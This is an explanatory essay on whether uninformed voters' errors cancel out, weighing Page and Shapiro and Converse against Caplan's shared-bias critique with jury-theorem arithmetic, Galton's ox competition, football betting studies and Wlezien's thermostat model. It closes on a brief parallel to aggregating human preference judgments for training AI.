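# Do Uninformed Voters' Errors Cancel Out? The Miracle of Aggregation, Shared Bias, and AI Preference Data

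## The claim that voters' errors cancel, and the reply that they do not

The miracle of aggregation is the claim that an electorate in which most people know little about politics can still decide as a well-informed electorate would. If uninformed voters err in opposite directions, their mistakes cancel out in the total, and the few informed voters decide the result. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1988) used fifty years of American opinion surveys to defend the public's good sense along these lines in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, and another political scientist, Philip Converse, published a similar argument in 1990. The economist Bryan Caplan (2006) replied in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that voters tend to make the same mistakes, so adding up their votes does not cancel them.

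### What voters know, and why they know so little

Both sides agree that most voters know little. Caplan collects the usual U.S. figures from earlier surveys. About half of Americans did not know that each state has two senators, and three-quarters did not know how long a senator's term lasts. More than half could not name their representative in Congress, and 40% could name neither of their senators. About 70% could say which party controlled the House of Representatives and 60% which party controlled the Senate, but guessing between the two parties would be right half the time. These levels of knowledge had hardly changed since polling began. Americans were not unusual, since international comparisons put them at worst moderately below average.

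Later polls found similar results. In a poll of voters by the Kennedy Institute (2018), 39% did not know that each state has two senators and 54% did not know that a senator serves six years. In a Pew Research Center survey (2023), 44% chose the correct length of a Senate term and 75% knew that Supreme Court justices serve for life. In the most recent poll, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania questioned 1,034 adults in August 2026. Rozansky (2026) reports in *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* that 35% could not name all three branches. Asked which rights the First Amendment protects, 73% named freedom of speech, 43% freedom of religion and 12% the right to petition the government; 24% could not name any.

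These averages are low, but a few people know a great deal. *If Democracies Need Informed Voters, How Can They Thrive While Expanding Enfranchisement?* quotes Converse's summary that "the mean is low and the variance high." The cancelling argument depends on the informed minority, because some informed votes must remain once the other voters' errors have offset each other.

The standard explanation for the low average goes back to the economist Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In a passage reprinted by the blog Cafe Hayek (2017), Downs argues that a single vote is lost among all the others. A citizen therefore enjoys the benefits of a well-informed electorate without having studied anything, and cannot produce those benefits by studying if everyone else is badly informed. Either way, studying takes time and changes nothing. Suppose that the better candidate would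 be worth $1,000 to someone whose vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. The expected return on finding out which candidate is better is a tenth of a cent. Economists call the decision not to study rational ignorance because it is a sensible use of the individual's time, though the country as a whole may be worse off for it.

In *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Jeffrey Friedman disputed that voters' ignorance is rational. He argued that the tiny odds of casting a decisive vote can explain people's behaviour only if people know about those odds. Someone who believes that every vote counts, and still never reads a newspaper, is ignorant for some other reason. The objection matters a good deal for anyone who wants to cure ignorance, but less for whether voters' errors cancel, because both accounts leave voters equally uninformed and neither predicts which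 way an uninformed voter will err.

According to Caplan, economists and like-minded political scientists and law professors saw rational ignorance as a reason to distrust government intervention in markets. They argued that even if a policy might work in theory, hopelessly uninformed voters were unlikely to elect people who would carry it out. Anyone with more faith in democratic government had to either deny the survey results, which was difficult, or show that voters' ignorance does less damage than it seems to.

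### The rescue

Survey researchers had independently formed an unfavourable view of the public, as Page and Shapiro recount. The big election studies of the 1950s and early 1960s portrayed Americans as knowing and caring little about politics, and as apparently voting from party habit or social background. Then in 1964 Converse showed that individuals' political attitudes were unstable and only loosely connected, which "seemed for a while to close the case". Converse later supplied one of the two best-known arguments in the public's defence.

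Page and Shapiro did not dispute most of those findings, but they studied collective opinion, meaning the distribution of answers in a whole population, such as the percentage in favour of a policy. They gave two reasons why that percentage could be reliable even when individual answers were not. First, individual answers contain measurement errors, as when one respondent mishears the question and another ticks a box to end the interview, and these errors cancel across a large sample. Second, people's opinions do change temporarily, but some people move towards a policy in the same month that others move away from it, so the percentage stays close to what people think in the longer run.

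Converse's version rests on nearly the same statistics, so Althaus treats the two as a single "collective rationality" model in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. Both are related to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, about majorities of people who are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Caplan traces the phrase "miracle of aggregation" to Converse's 1990 chapter. In Caplan's extreme example, 99% of voters choose between two candidates at random and split almost evenly, so the remaining 1% picks the winner.

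That claim is stronger than the one Page and Shapiro needed. When errors in a survey cancel, the result reflects the public's lasting leanings, but this doesn't show that an informed public would have the same ones. For that, Page and Shapiro relied on other mechanisms. People take cues from leaders, groups and acquaintances they trust, and the gist of public debate among experts and commentators eventually reaches most people through the news. An American in the 1980s could hold a reasonable view on arming rebels against a socialist government in Central America without being sure of the difference between Nicaragua and El Salvador.

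They also recognised the main exception to their defence of the public. If officials mislead people, or if the news slants in one direction, many people will err in the same direction, and averaging will not cancel their errors. They suspected American news of several such slants, including a nationalistic one and one in favour of whichever party held power, and they worried more about the quality of political information than about the capacity of citizens.

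### Caplan's reply

In *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, a set of lecture notes, Caplan grants that if you average millions of random errors, the result is the same as if everyone were fully informed. He then asks why anybody should believe that voters' errors are random. On this view, the quiz results about senators and constitutional rights help neither side, because they measure only how much voters don't know. The two sides disagree about whether voters who don't know something tend to believe the same wrong thing.

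Caplan's example is an election in which two candidates compete over how far to protect domestic industry with tariffs. If voters misjudge tariffs at random, some who would prefer the results of free trade mistakenly vote for protection, about as many make the opposite mistake, and the outcome is the same as if nobody had been confused. But if voters in general overrate what tariffs do for the country, many people make the first mistake and very few make the second. To win, candidates have to offer what voters ask for, so the typical voter ends up with more protection than he or she would have chosen after seeing the results.

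Caplan's main evidence that real voters' errors do not cancel is a survey that put the same economic questions to economists and to the general public. He also makes a less rigorous argument from the history of economics, which explains much of the book's tone. The nineteenth-century French writer Frédéric Bastiat refuted dozens of popular arguments for protection but did not address popular bad arguments for free trade. Caplan says that bad arguments for free trade existed, but virtually none were popular. Economists who teach introductory courses still expect each year's students to arrive with the same misconceptions as the last, yet when they do research on politics, they build models in which the average voter understands the economy correctly.

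Some economists thought the models were right. George Stigler, whom Caplan quotes as an opponent, considered tariffs that had lasted for decades to be purposeful, and thought it obscurantist to blame them on confusion. The classroom evidence shows that laypeople differ from economists in a consistent direction, but a shared error in either group could explain that difference.

Caplan (2008) later summed up the position in *Majorities Against Utility*, writing that voters' errors "compound rather than cancel". "Compound" is a little strong for an average, because a shared error stays the same size as more people join the group, while the effect of independent errors shrinks.

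### Noise, shared bias and the benchmark

Suppose a hundred neighbours each weigh the same suitcase at home. Some of their scales read a little heavy and others a little light, with no common direction. This is noise, or random error, and the average will be close to the true weight even if no single reading is. Now suppose all the scales came from a factory that set them two kilos heavy. This is shared bias, or systematic error. The average is now two kilos too high, and adding another thousand neighbours with the same make of scale will not bring it down. If the readings cluster tightly, the wrong average can also look convincing.

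Readings alone can't distinguish a 22-kilo suitcase on accurate scales from a 20-kilo suitcase on scales that read two kilos too high. To tell which it is, someone has to test the scales with a suitcase of known weight. That weight is the benchmark, the standard against which a reading, or an opinion, counts as an error. Arithmetic can show whether noise cancels, but nobody can tell whether a group has a shared bias without a benchmark, and much of the dispute over Caplan's evidence is about whether he has a good one.

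Most groups make both random and shared errors. When the Pew Research Center asked how long a Senate term is, 44% correctly said six years, the length set by the Constitution, while 28% said four, 14% said two and 7% said eight. So 42% guessed too short and 7% too long. Two of the three wrong options were too short, so blind guessing would have produced twice as many short answers as long ones. The actual ratio was six to one. The average answer, among people who gave one, was just under five years, and a bigger sample would not move it to six.

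But six was still the most popular answer, so those respondents would have got it right if they had been voting on the length of a Senate term. Caplan makes the same allowance in a footnote, where he says that if peace is clearly the better choice, a slight public bias towards war will not be enough to produce one. A shared bias always distorts an average, but it distorts a choice between fixed options only when it is large enough to tip the majority.

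### Facts, means and wants

What can serve as a benchmark depends on what the group is trying to get right.

Sometimes the correct answer is a matter of fact. Most of the well-known examples of crowd wisdom are of this kind, including two that Caplan borrows from the journalist James Surowiecki. In one, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was off by one pound. In the other, studio audiences on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* favoured the correct answer 91% of the time. The meaning of "error" is clear in these cases because the guesses can be checked against a known answer, such as the ox's measured weight.

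Political questions are more often about how to reach a goal people already share. Nearly everyone wants the country to be richer, and a given tariff will either make it richer or not. So there is a right answer, but no one can find it by running the country twice, once with the tariff and once without. The benchmark for voters' answers has to come from theory, indirect evidence or expert judgment, and a critic can challenge any of these.

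Two people can agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about how much income a country should give up to keep a steel town alive. Neither is mistaken in the way a person can be about the weight of an ox, because they differ in what they want. Surveys of what people want do contain measurement errors, including shared ones. Althaus notes that a slight change in a question's wording can drastically shift the pattern of answers. It is much harder to say when the want itself is mistaken. Page and Shapiro proposed that a person's true preferences are the ones they would hold given full and accurate information, but conceded that such preferences are unknowable because nobody has full information. They also asked who would judge the public's interests better if the public judges them poorly.

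Researchers can still estimate how opinions would shift if people knew more, and Caplan relies on such estimates. In his view, they can show that a policy is bad given the values people already have, but not whether it is bad in some more objective sense.

Answers to an ordinary survey question usually reflect both beliefs and values. Whether someone favours a higher tariff on steel depends on what they think the tariff is now, what they expect a higher one to do, and how much they care about steelworkers compared with people who buy cars. When the public and the economists disagree, they could differ on any of these, and only some of those differences are errors.

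Developers who train AI systems on many people's judgments of which answer is better have the same problem. Collecting more judgments cancels out individual errors but keeps any leaning the judges share. Whether developers should correct that leaning or respect it depends on whether the judges were assessing a fact, choosing a means to an end, or saying what they like.

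## How random errors cancel and how a small shared lean stops them

In Caplan's extreme electorate, 99% of voters choose at random and the other 1% decide the winner. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens, and how small a shared lean among the 99% would make the informed voters lose.

### A few informed voters among many guessers

Suppose there are two options on a ballot and one of them is better. A share q of the voters is informed, and each informed voter picks the better option with probability π (here just a label, not 3.14). Everyone else picks it with probability 1/2 + b. If b is zero, the uninformed voters are in effect tossing coins. If b is negative, they lean towards the worse option. All of them vote independently. The better option's expected share of the vote is then

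1/2 + q(π − 1/2) + (1 − q)b

In a large electorate, the better option's vote share is very close to its expected share, so it wins when q(π − 1/2) + (1 − q)b is above zero. The first term is the lead that informed voters give the better option, and the second is what uninformed voters add to or subtract from that lead.

In Caplan's case q is 0.01, π is 1 and b is zero, so the better option's expected vote share is 50.5%. Its chance of winning depends on how many people vote. Among 10,000 voters, 100 are informed and 9,900 toss coins. The coin-tossers give each side 4,950 votes on average, but the count typically strays from that by about 50, and moving 50 votes from one side to the other would erase a lead of 100. The better option wins about 84% of the time. Among a million voters, the lead is 10,000 and the coin-tossers' count typically strays by only about 500, so the better option practically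 always wins. The miracle of aggregation works because the lead grows in proportion to the electorate, while the random scatter grows only with its square root.

Now let the uninformed voters pick the better option 49% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody who talked to a few of them would notice the difference. But the better option's expected share drops to 49.5%, and its chances of winning look like this:

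| Number of voters | Uninformed voters toss coins | Uninformed voters lean one point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The break-even lean is just over half a percentage point. Above that, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely, for the same reason that it makes the right result more likely below that point.

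Caplan uses a 1% informed minority to make the miracle look as impressive as possible, but so small a minority also makes the miracle very fragile. If 10% of voters are informed and unanimous, the rest can lean the wrong way by about 5.6 points before the better option loses. If 20% are informed but only 70% of them get it right, the limit is 5 points. The outcome depends on how large the shared bias is compared with the lead that informed voters provide.

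### Condorcet's theorem and the trouble with independence

Condorcet's jury theorem works on the same principle without dividing the voters into groups. If votes are independent and every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. When each person is right 55% of the time, the majority vote of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and that of 1,001 people about 99.9% of the time.

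When p is below one half, the theorem's result reverses, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives the example that most people believe Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada. It is east of Reno, even though it is on the coast and Reno is inland. A vote of ten thousand people would therefore be more likely to give the wrong answer than a vote of ten.

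Voters don't all have to be equally accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority in a very large electorate is almost sure to be right if independent voters are right more than half the time on average, even if many of them do worse than chance. For example, voters in Caplan's electorate are right 50.5% of the time on average, and it does about as well as an electorate in which every voter is right 50.5% of the time.

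Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely an electorate is to meet this condition if nothing is known about its voters. The paper draws each voter's probability of being right from a distribution centred on one half, and the theorem's conclusion then fails with probability one. The two-group model helps to explain why. If some voters are certain to be right and the average is still one half, the others must be right less than half the time, by just enough to cancel the informed voters' lead. The miracle requires uninformed voters to be neutral, which is a stronger assumption than that we know nothing about them.

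The result depends heavily on drawing each voter's competence separately. Romaniega Sancho points out that the theorem no longer fails for certain if all voters share a single unknown competence. If that competence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the theorem holds half the time, and the other half of the time the majority in a large electorate is almost sure to be wrong. Neither assumption is evidence about real voters, but under both, anyone who relies on cancellation needs a reason to think voters do better than chance.

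Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's but doesn't make the votes independent, because voters see much of the same evidence and share a language and ways of thinking about a problem. If a witness lies convincingly, jurors who have never spoken to one another will tend to make the same mistake, so learning that one juror got the verdict wrong is a reason to expect that the others did too.

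One repair is to assume only that people judge independently once the shared evidence is fixed. That is much more plausible, but it causes trouble for the other condition, that each person is usually right, because people who are usually right overall are not usually right when the evidence misleads them. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. In the other 20% it misleads, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. A single voter is therefore right in 56% of all cases. The majority of a million voters is right only when the evidence points the right way, so it is right in 80% of cases, and adding another million voters does not raise that figure.

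For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that larger groups tend to do better but rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible. Discussion before the vote gives people more sources in common, which makes their judgments less independent, but it usually also makes each person better informed. In the example, discussion would help a large electorate only if it reduced the 20% of cases in which the evidence misleads most people.

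### The error of an average

When people give estimates instead of votes, a formula separates what numbers can fix from what they can't. Statisticians usually measure error by its square, averaged over many repetitions, and this mean squared error is equal to the bias squared plus the variance. Bias is how far off the estimate is on average, and variance is how much it scatters around its own average. Suppose n people share the same bias, each person's estimate has variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ (zero if the errors are unrelated, one if they always move together). The error of the group's average is then

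mean squared error = bias² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the last part shrinks as n grows. The rest is a floor.

In the suitcase example, the neighbours' scales all read two kilos heavy, and their readings also scatter by about three kilos, with no correlation between neighbours. A single reading is typically off by 3.6 kilos. The average of a hundred readings is off by 2.02 kilos and the average of a million by 2.00, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first hundred neighbours.

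Scales with no factory fault can still share an error if they respond to damp, so that they all read a little heavy on some days and a little light on others. Over many days the bias is zero. But if the damp gives the errors a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million readings taken on the same day is typically off by about 0.95 kilos, no better than the average of ten scales with unrelated errors. In general, if people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of a crowd of any size is no more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent people. Someone who weighs the suitcase on only one day can't tell damp from a factory fault, because either one shifts all the readings in the same direction. Most elections are also held only once, so their results can't show whether a shared error is temporary or lasting.

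An experiment on football forecasts shows the floor in practice. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* compared people's probabilities for the outcomes of 48 matches with the probabilities implied by betting odds. Among people who reasoned analytically, one person was off by 21.0 points on average, a crowd of five by 16.8 and a crowd of ten by 16.2, so doubling the crowd barely helped. When crowds mixed analytical and intuitive judges, the average error was 19.9 points for one person, 12.1 for five and 11.1 for ten. Five mixed judges were therefore closer to the odds than ten analytical ones. The odds are an imperfect benchmark because they are themselves forecasts, but both kinds of crowd were measured against the same odds.

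### Right winner, wrong percentage

Random errors can shrink a majority even when they don't change which side wins. Suppose that 40% of the public is informed and favours a policy by 80 to 20, while the other 60% guess and split evenly. The informed supporters make up 32% of the public and the guessers in favour add another 30%, so a poll shows 62% support. Assuming the guessers would also split 80 to 20 if they knew more, support in a fully informed public would be 80%. The policy has a majority in both cases, but with 62% it would fail if it needed two-thirds.

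The guesses don't cancel here, even though each is a coin toss, because more people can err in one direction than in the other. Of every 100 people, 60 guess. If informed, 48 of them would support the policy and 12 would oppose it. Half of each group guesses wrong, so the policy loses 24 supporters and gains 6, and support falls from 80% to 62%. Guessing pulls any percentage towards 50, and a larger sample only measures the distorted figure more precisely. This matters to anyone who reads a poll to find out how widely people support a policy, though not to someone who only wants to know which side is ahead.

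### When candidates can move

The two-group model has two fixed options, but candidates can usually adjust what they offer. Caplan uses a standard model of competition between candidates to show what happens to voters' errors when the options can change.

When two candidates differ on how much protection from imports to offer, each voter picks the one whose position is nearer to their own. The median voter is the one for whom as many voters want more protection as want less. The candidate closer to the median voter wins, so both candidates move towards that voter's position. If the median voter wants an average tariff of 3%, both candidates end up offering about 3%.

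To put numbers on Caplan's tariff example, suppose the median voter would want a 3% tariff if they understood what tariffs do. If voters' errors are random, some ask for nothing and others ask for 6%, but the median stays near 3%. If instead all voters overrate tariffs and ask for four points more than they otherwise would, the median rises to 7%. A candidate who offered 3% would serve the median voter better but lose to a rival who offered 7%. Each extra point of shared error adds a point to the tariff, with no break-even point as there was with two fixed options.

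The model assumes that voters judge candidates by what they promise. A politician who expects voters to punish poor economic results has some reason to offer less protection than they ask for. But voters who misunderstand tariffs may not connect those results with the tariff, and could then punish politicians who weren't responsible.

Random errors can do harm in this model too. Suppose 60% of voters would want no tariff if they understood the subject. They can't ask for less than zero, so, as with the poll, random errors can move their answers in only one direction. Those who err downward still ask for zero, while those who err upward ask for a tariff. If half of the 60% err upward, only 30% of the electorate still wants free trade, and the median voter wants some protection.

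### An ox and a point spread

The best-known case of successful cancellation comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton described a competition in which people paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and had 787 left. The conditions were close to ideal because entrants wrote down their own guesses, the fee discouraged joke entries, and no one gave speeches to sway the entrants.

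The average guess was 1,197 pounds, which was also the ox's weight. Caplan repeats the usual account that the average was off by one pound, but Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found that Galton had miscopied the ox's weight as 1,198 pounds. Individual guesses scattered by about 62 pounds. If 787 errors of that size are independent, their average should be off by around two pounds, so any bias the guessers shared can't have been more than a few pounds.

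Galton preferred the median because no majority would call it too high or too low. The median was 1,208 pounds, 11 too heavy. The average was exactly right because the low guesses, though fewer, were further off. From the rankings that Wallis reports, 434 people guessed too high, 352 guessed too low and one got it exactly right. If the organisers had asked for a vote on whether the ox weighed more than 1,197 pounds, the majority would apparently have been wrong.

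Galton thought the average competitor was probably about as well equipped to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907) disagreed in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*. Such competitions were popular in Cornwall, where he suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers and others who had to estimate cattle weights for their work. Neither man knew how many of the Plymouth entrants did such work, and Galton said only that they included butchers and farmers. If Perry-Coste was right, we can learn from the ox competition what happens when many fairly competent people make unrelated mistakes, but little about an electorate of beginners.

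The ox is also only one example. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the evidence for crowd wisdom consists of anecdotes like this one, and that some of the crowd's success is automatic. If the truth lies above the median guess, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, so beating about half the entrants is no achievement. Results over longer records are less dramatic. In *Goal-line oracles*, a crowd predicted football results over 38 rounds and got 52.1% right, against 48.1% for the best of the four people who took part in every round. But when the researchers combined the same crowd's predictions by taking the median, it scored 47.6%, slightly worse than that person.

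American football fans did less well as a crowd when they bet on games. Bookmakers set a point spread, which is a head start for the weaker team. When the New England Patriots were favourites by 6.5 points over the Pittsburgh Steelers, a bet on the Patriots paid only if they won by seven or more. A good spread gives either bet an even chance. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran a season-long experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games. They had raised the spreads so that bets on the favourites would lose more often than they won. A wise crowd would have bet on the underdogs.

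The fans picked the favourites 89% of the time, according to a University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010). When the researchers warned bettors that they had raised the spreads, the figure fell only to 83%. The bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues link this to how people explained their wins and losses, which reinforced their reliance on intuition.

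Simmons describes the intuition in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. People first ask who will win the game, and the answer is usually the favourite. They should then adjust for the spread, but they rarely abandon that first impression. Expertise in related subjects doesn't prevent this. In a contest at Wharton, where Simmons taught, all of his colleagues who took part picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

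Bettors also share a lean when nobody has altered the spreads. Columbia Economics Review's *Behavioral Economics in the Age of Sportsbooks* describes the economist Steven Levitt's study of about 20,000 bets on professional football games. In nearly half of the games, two-thirds of the bets were on the same side, most often the favourite or the home team. This weakens one of Caplan's concessions to crowd wisdom, that betting odds predict sporting events very well. Football spreads are accurate, but Data Colada explains that bookmakers set out to make them accurate and do not simply move them until the money is even, so much of the accuracy may come from the bookmakers rather than the crowd.

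The fans in the experiment were enthusiasts with money at stake, so ignorance and indifference are poor explanations for their mistake. When Simmons and colleagues had fans estimate how many points a team would win by, instead of choosing a side against the spread, the predictions were unbiased and more accurate. People estimating a margin can guess too high or too low, as the Plymouth competitors could with the ox, whereas people choosing a side all start from the same first impression, which favors the same team.

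## What the stability of public opinion shows about collective rationality

Pollsters can ask the public the same question year after year. Page and Shapiro found that the results are usually stable, and that when they do change there is nearly always an obvious reason. This suggests that the public is less fickle than its critics have claimed. The stability is good evidence that polls measure something real, but much weaker evidence that the public is right, because people can hold a shared mistaken belief as steadily as a correct one.

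### Half a century of repeated questions

Page and Shapiro looked for every national survey since the 1930s that had asked Americans what their government should do. They gathered more than 10,000 questions from commercial pollsters, universities, broadcasters and newspapers, as they describe in *Le public rationnel et la démocratie* (2001), the French translation of a 1993 chapter. Pollsters had asked 1,128 of these questions at least twice in identical words, so a change in wording could not explain a change in the answers.

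They compared the percentages from one poll to the next and counted a difference of six points or more as a real change, because sampling error could explain anything smaller. Opinion never changed significantly on 58% of the questions (63% for domestic policy and 51% for foreign policy). The remaining 473 questions produced 556 significant changes, of which 44% were smaller than 10 points. Only 73 changes were 20 points or more. Their 1982 article used a smaller, preliminary set of questions, so its figures are not interchangeable with these.

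Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to show whether opinion went back and forth. Page and Shapiro counted opinion on a question as fluctuating if it shifted significantly one way and then the other within two years, or shifted at least three times within four years. They found fluctuations on 31 questions, or 18%.

These figures probably overstate how changeable the public is, because pollsters are more likely to repeat a question when they expect opinion to have changed. But the six-point rule also misses some changes that matter, since a policy whose support fell from 52% to 47% would lose its majority and still count as stable.

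In a separate study of television news, Page, Shapiro and a colleague examined 80 questions that pollsters had repeated within weeks or months. Support in the first poll explained 85% of the variance in support in the second, so policies that were popular in the first poll were nearly always popular in the second. But if support typically varied by 20 points from one policy to another, the part that earlier opinion didn't explain would still be about 8 points. What television news broadcast between the two polls accounted for most of the change, and reports of what experts and commentators thought had especially large effects.

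### From steady answers to a rational public

Page and Shapiro concluded that collective opinion is stable and real, that its changes are predictable, and that it responds sensibly to events. The counts above support the claim of stability well. They are also evidence against the political scientist Gabriel Almond's 1950 argument that Americans' views on foreign policy quickly returned to where they had been once a threat eased.

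Stable poll results don't show that people hold real opinions, as Page and Shapiro themselves pointed out. If everyone answered by mentally tossing a coin, every poll would come out at about 50%, and opinion would look stable even though nobody had an opinion. But actual results are often lopsided and differ sensibly from one policy to another. In March 1988, 68% of Americans said that the country was spending too little on health and 66% said the same of education, but only 17% said it of defence. About 90% thought abortion should be legal if the woman's health was in serious danger, and about 40% thought so if she was single and did not want to marry.

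Lopsided results also limit how many people can be guessing at random, though not how many can share a mistake. If 90% of those with an opinion say yes, at most 20% can be guessing, because half of the guessers would say no.

Page and Shapiro tested whether changes in opinion were predictable by looking up what was happening in the world at the time of each one. In December 1967, nearly 60% of Americans with an opinion called themselves "hawks" on the Vietnam War. After the Tet offensive, a surprise attack by Communist forces early in 1968, the figure rose to 73%, then fell to 51% by early April as politicians and news commentators turned against the war. Other changes took decades. Support for black and white students attending the same schools rose from 30% in 1942 to 92% in 1985.

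As they acknowledged, the hardest claim to establish is that the public responds *sensibly*. Their examples are reasonable. Support for a military response rises when another country attacks American forces, and fewer people want to spend money on the space programme during a recession. But they looked for explanations when they already knew which way opinion had moved, and they could nearly always find one that fit in fifty years of wars, recessions and social change. The television study is less open to this objection because the researchers measured the news separately from the polls. But it shows only that news changes opinion, and the news may be wrong.

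One of their own examples shows that a predictable change in opinion isn't necessarily a sensible one. The share of Americans with an opinion who said that members of the Communist Party should not be allowed to speak on the radio rose from 49% in 1946 to 77% in January 1954. The Cold War and Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against alleged Communists easily explain the rise. Whether it was a sensible response depends on how dangerous American Communists were, which opinion polls can't establish.

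Page and Shapiro's definition of "rational" allows for this. They mean that opinion is reasonable and understandable given the information people have, and they say explicitly that it need not be correct. Caplan argues that voters are wrong about what policies do, so his claim and theirs could both be true of the same public.

### The public as a thermostat

Some survey questions can make stable opinions look changeable. The share of Americans who said that the country spent too little on defence was between 15% and 20% in the early 1970s. It reached 61% in 1980, then fell back to its old level after Ronald Reagan became president and defence spending rose. People could have changed their answers in this way while wanting the same military budget throughout, because "too little" is relative to current spending.

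The political scientist Christopher Wlezien built a theory on this point. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops calling when it is warm enough. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is how much more the public asks for. If spending rises and people's preferred level stays the same, demand for more spending should fall. Nobody needs an exact sum in mind for this to work, as long as some people want more than others and they notice roughly what the government is doing.

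Wlezien measured demand for defence spending as the percentage of people who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". Between 1977 and 1991, each 1% increase in the money Congress approved for defence, after inflation, lowered demand by 2.70 points, allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The estimate also implies that the public's preferred level of spending was rising. If dislike of the Soviet Union had stayed constant, the defence budget would have had to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep demand level. The estimate is based on only fifteen yearly changes, but the effect was almost as large when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the biggest increases.

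People answering at random could not have produced this pattern. It also did not come only from an informed few, because people at every level of education responded to changes in the defence budget. This thermostatic response is better evidence of a competent public than stable opinion is, since people had to learn which way policy had moved and adjust what they asked for.

The response to social spending was much weaker. A 1% increase in total spending on health, education, welfare, cities and the environment lowered net support by only 0.18 points. With the partial exception of welfare, people responded to the total rather than to each programme's budget.

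Opinions on different kinds of social spending also tend to rise and fall together. The political scientist James Stimson had found the same pattern across many more issues. He combined many survey questions into a single measure called policy mood, which is roughly how much the public wants the government to do. Wlezien's average for social spending followed Stimson's measure almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97.

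If the spending questions measure whether people want more than they are getting, and mood follows them so closely, then a conservative turn may mean that government has grown rather than that people's values have changed. A study by Christopher Ellis and Christopher Faricy, described in Washington Monthly, fits this reading. It found that the public became more conservative when the government spent more on direct benefits such as Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. In *The Macro Polity* (2002), Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and Stimson found that politicians respond to the public's mood and that the policies they adopt then change it.

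In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left?*, Wlezien's co-author Stuart Soroka called all this a mystery, given how little most people know about politics. As The Fulcrum summarises their solution, people can tell from newspapers and television whether spending is going up or down, and this information reaches everyone, not only the best informed. Most people can therefore learn the direction of spending from someone who has read the budget, without reading it themselves.

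### Why a steady bias leaves no trace

The trouble with all of this evidence is that it consists largely of comparisons between one time and another. The percentage in any poll can be split into three parts:

reported support = informed support + shared bias + sampling error

Informed support is what the poll would show if everyone understood the issue. Subtracting an earlier poll from a later one removes a shared bias that has stayed the same size.

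Suppose 45% of the public would favour a policy if they understood it, but a common misconception adds 15 points, so polls show 60% support year after year. Then an event gives people a good reason to like the policy more. Informed support rises to 55%, and polls now show 70%. Public opinion would pass all four of Page and Shapiro's tests, because it was stable while nothing happened, was never an even split, and moved in the right direction, by the right amount and for the right reason. Yet for years before the event, the majority favoured a policy that an informed majority would have opposed.

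A simpler example is the mistaken belief that Los Angeles is west of Reno. Most people who hold it will still hold it next year, and a long series of identical poll results would show only that the belief is stable.

The thermostatic model of public opinion also cannot detect a constant error. A thermostat that reads three degrees too low still turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms up, but it keeps the room three degrees too warm. Similarly, if voters consistently overestimate what a bigger defence budget would achieve, their preferred level of spending will be too high, but they will still ask for less when spending goes up. Wlezien's model uses yearly changes, so a constant error would not affect the estimate of 2.70 points.

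Comparing polls over time can reveal a bias that grows or shrinks, but only if evidence from outside the polls shows that the facts did not change in the same way. Without that evidence, a growing misconception looks the same as a public that is learning.

### Misled together

Americans' fear of the Soviet Union shows how hard it can be to tell whether the public is responding to real events or to a distorted picture of them. In Wlezien's estimates, each extra point of net dislike of the Soviet Union raised net support for defence spending by 0.66 points in the same year and another 0.60 the next. Page and Shapiro similarly attribute the growing demand for defence spending in the late 1970s to publicity about the Soviet arms build-up and Soviet activity in Africa, and use it as one example of a public that responds to events. But they also list "the Russian scares of the 1970s" among cases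 in which Americans received a distorted picture of the world. If the threat was exaggerated, the public responded sensibly to partly false information.

Page and Shapiro's list also includes the Gulf of Tonkin. In August 1964 the American government reported a second attack on its warships off North Vietnam, and Congress authorised the use of force. The attack almost certainly never took place. By Page and Shapiro's standard, the millions of people who supported retaliation after hearing the report were being sensible, even though they all made the same mistake.

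Page and Shapiro's two explanations of the public's competence are in tension. They use an extension of Condorcet's theorem, which requires people to judge independently, to explain how a crowd of poorly informed people could be collectively wise. They also say that these people keep up with events through experts and commentators whom everyone sees on television. But people who rely on the same experts are not judging independently, and the public's accuracy then depends mainly on those experts and on who chooses them. Page and Shapiro raise this problem themselves, and ask who funds the experts and who decides which ones deserve a hearing.

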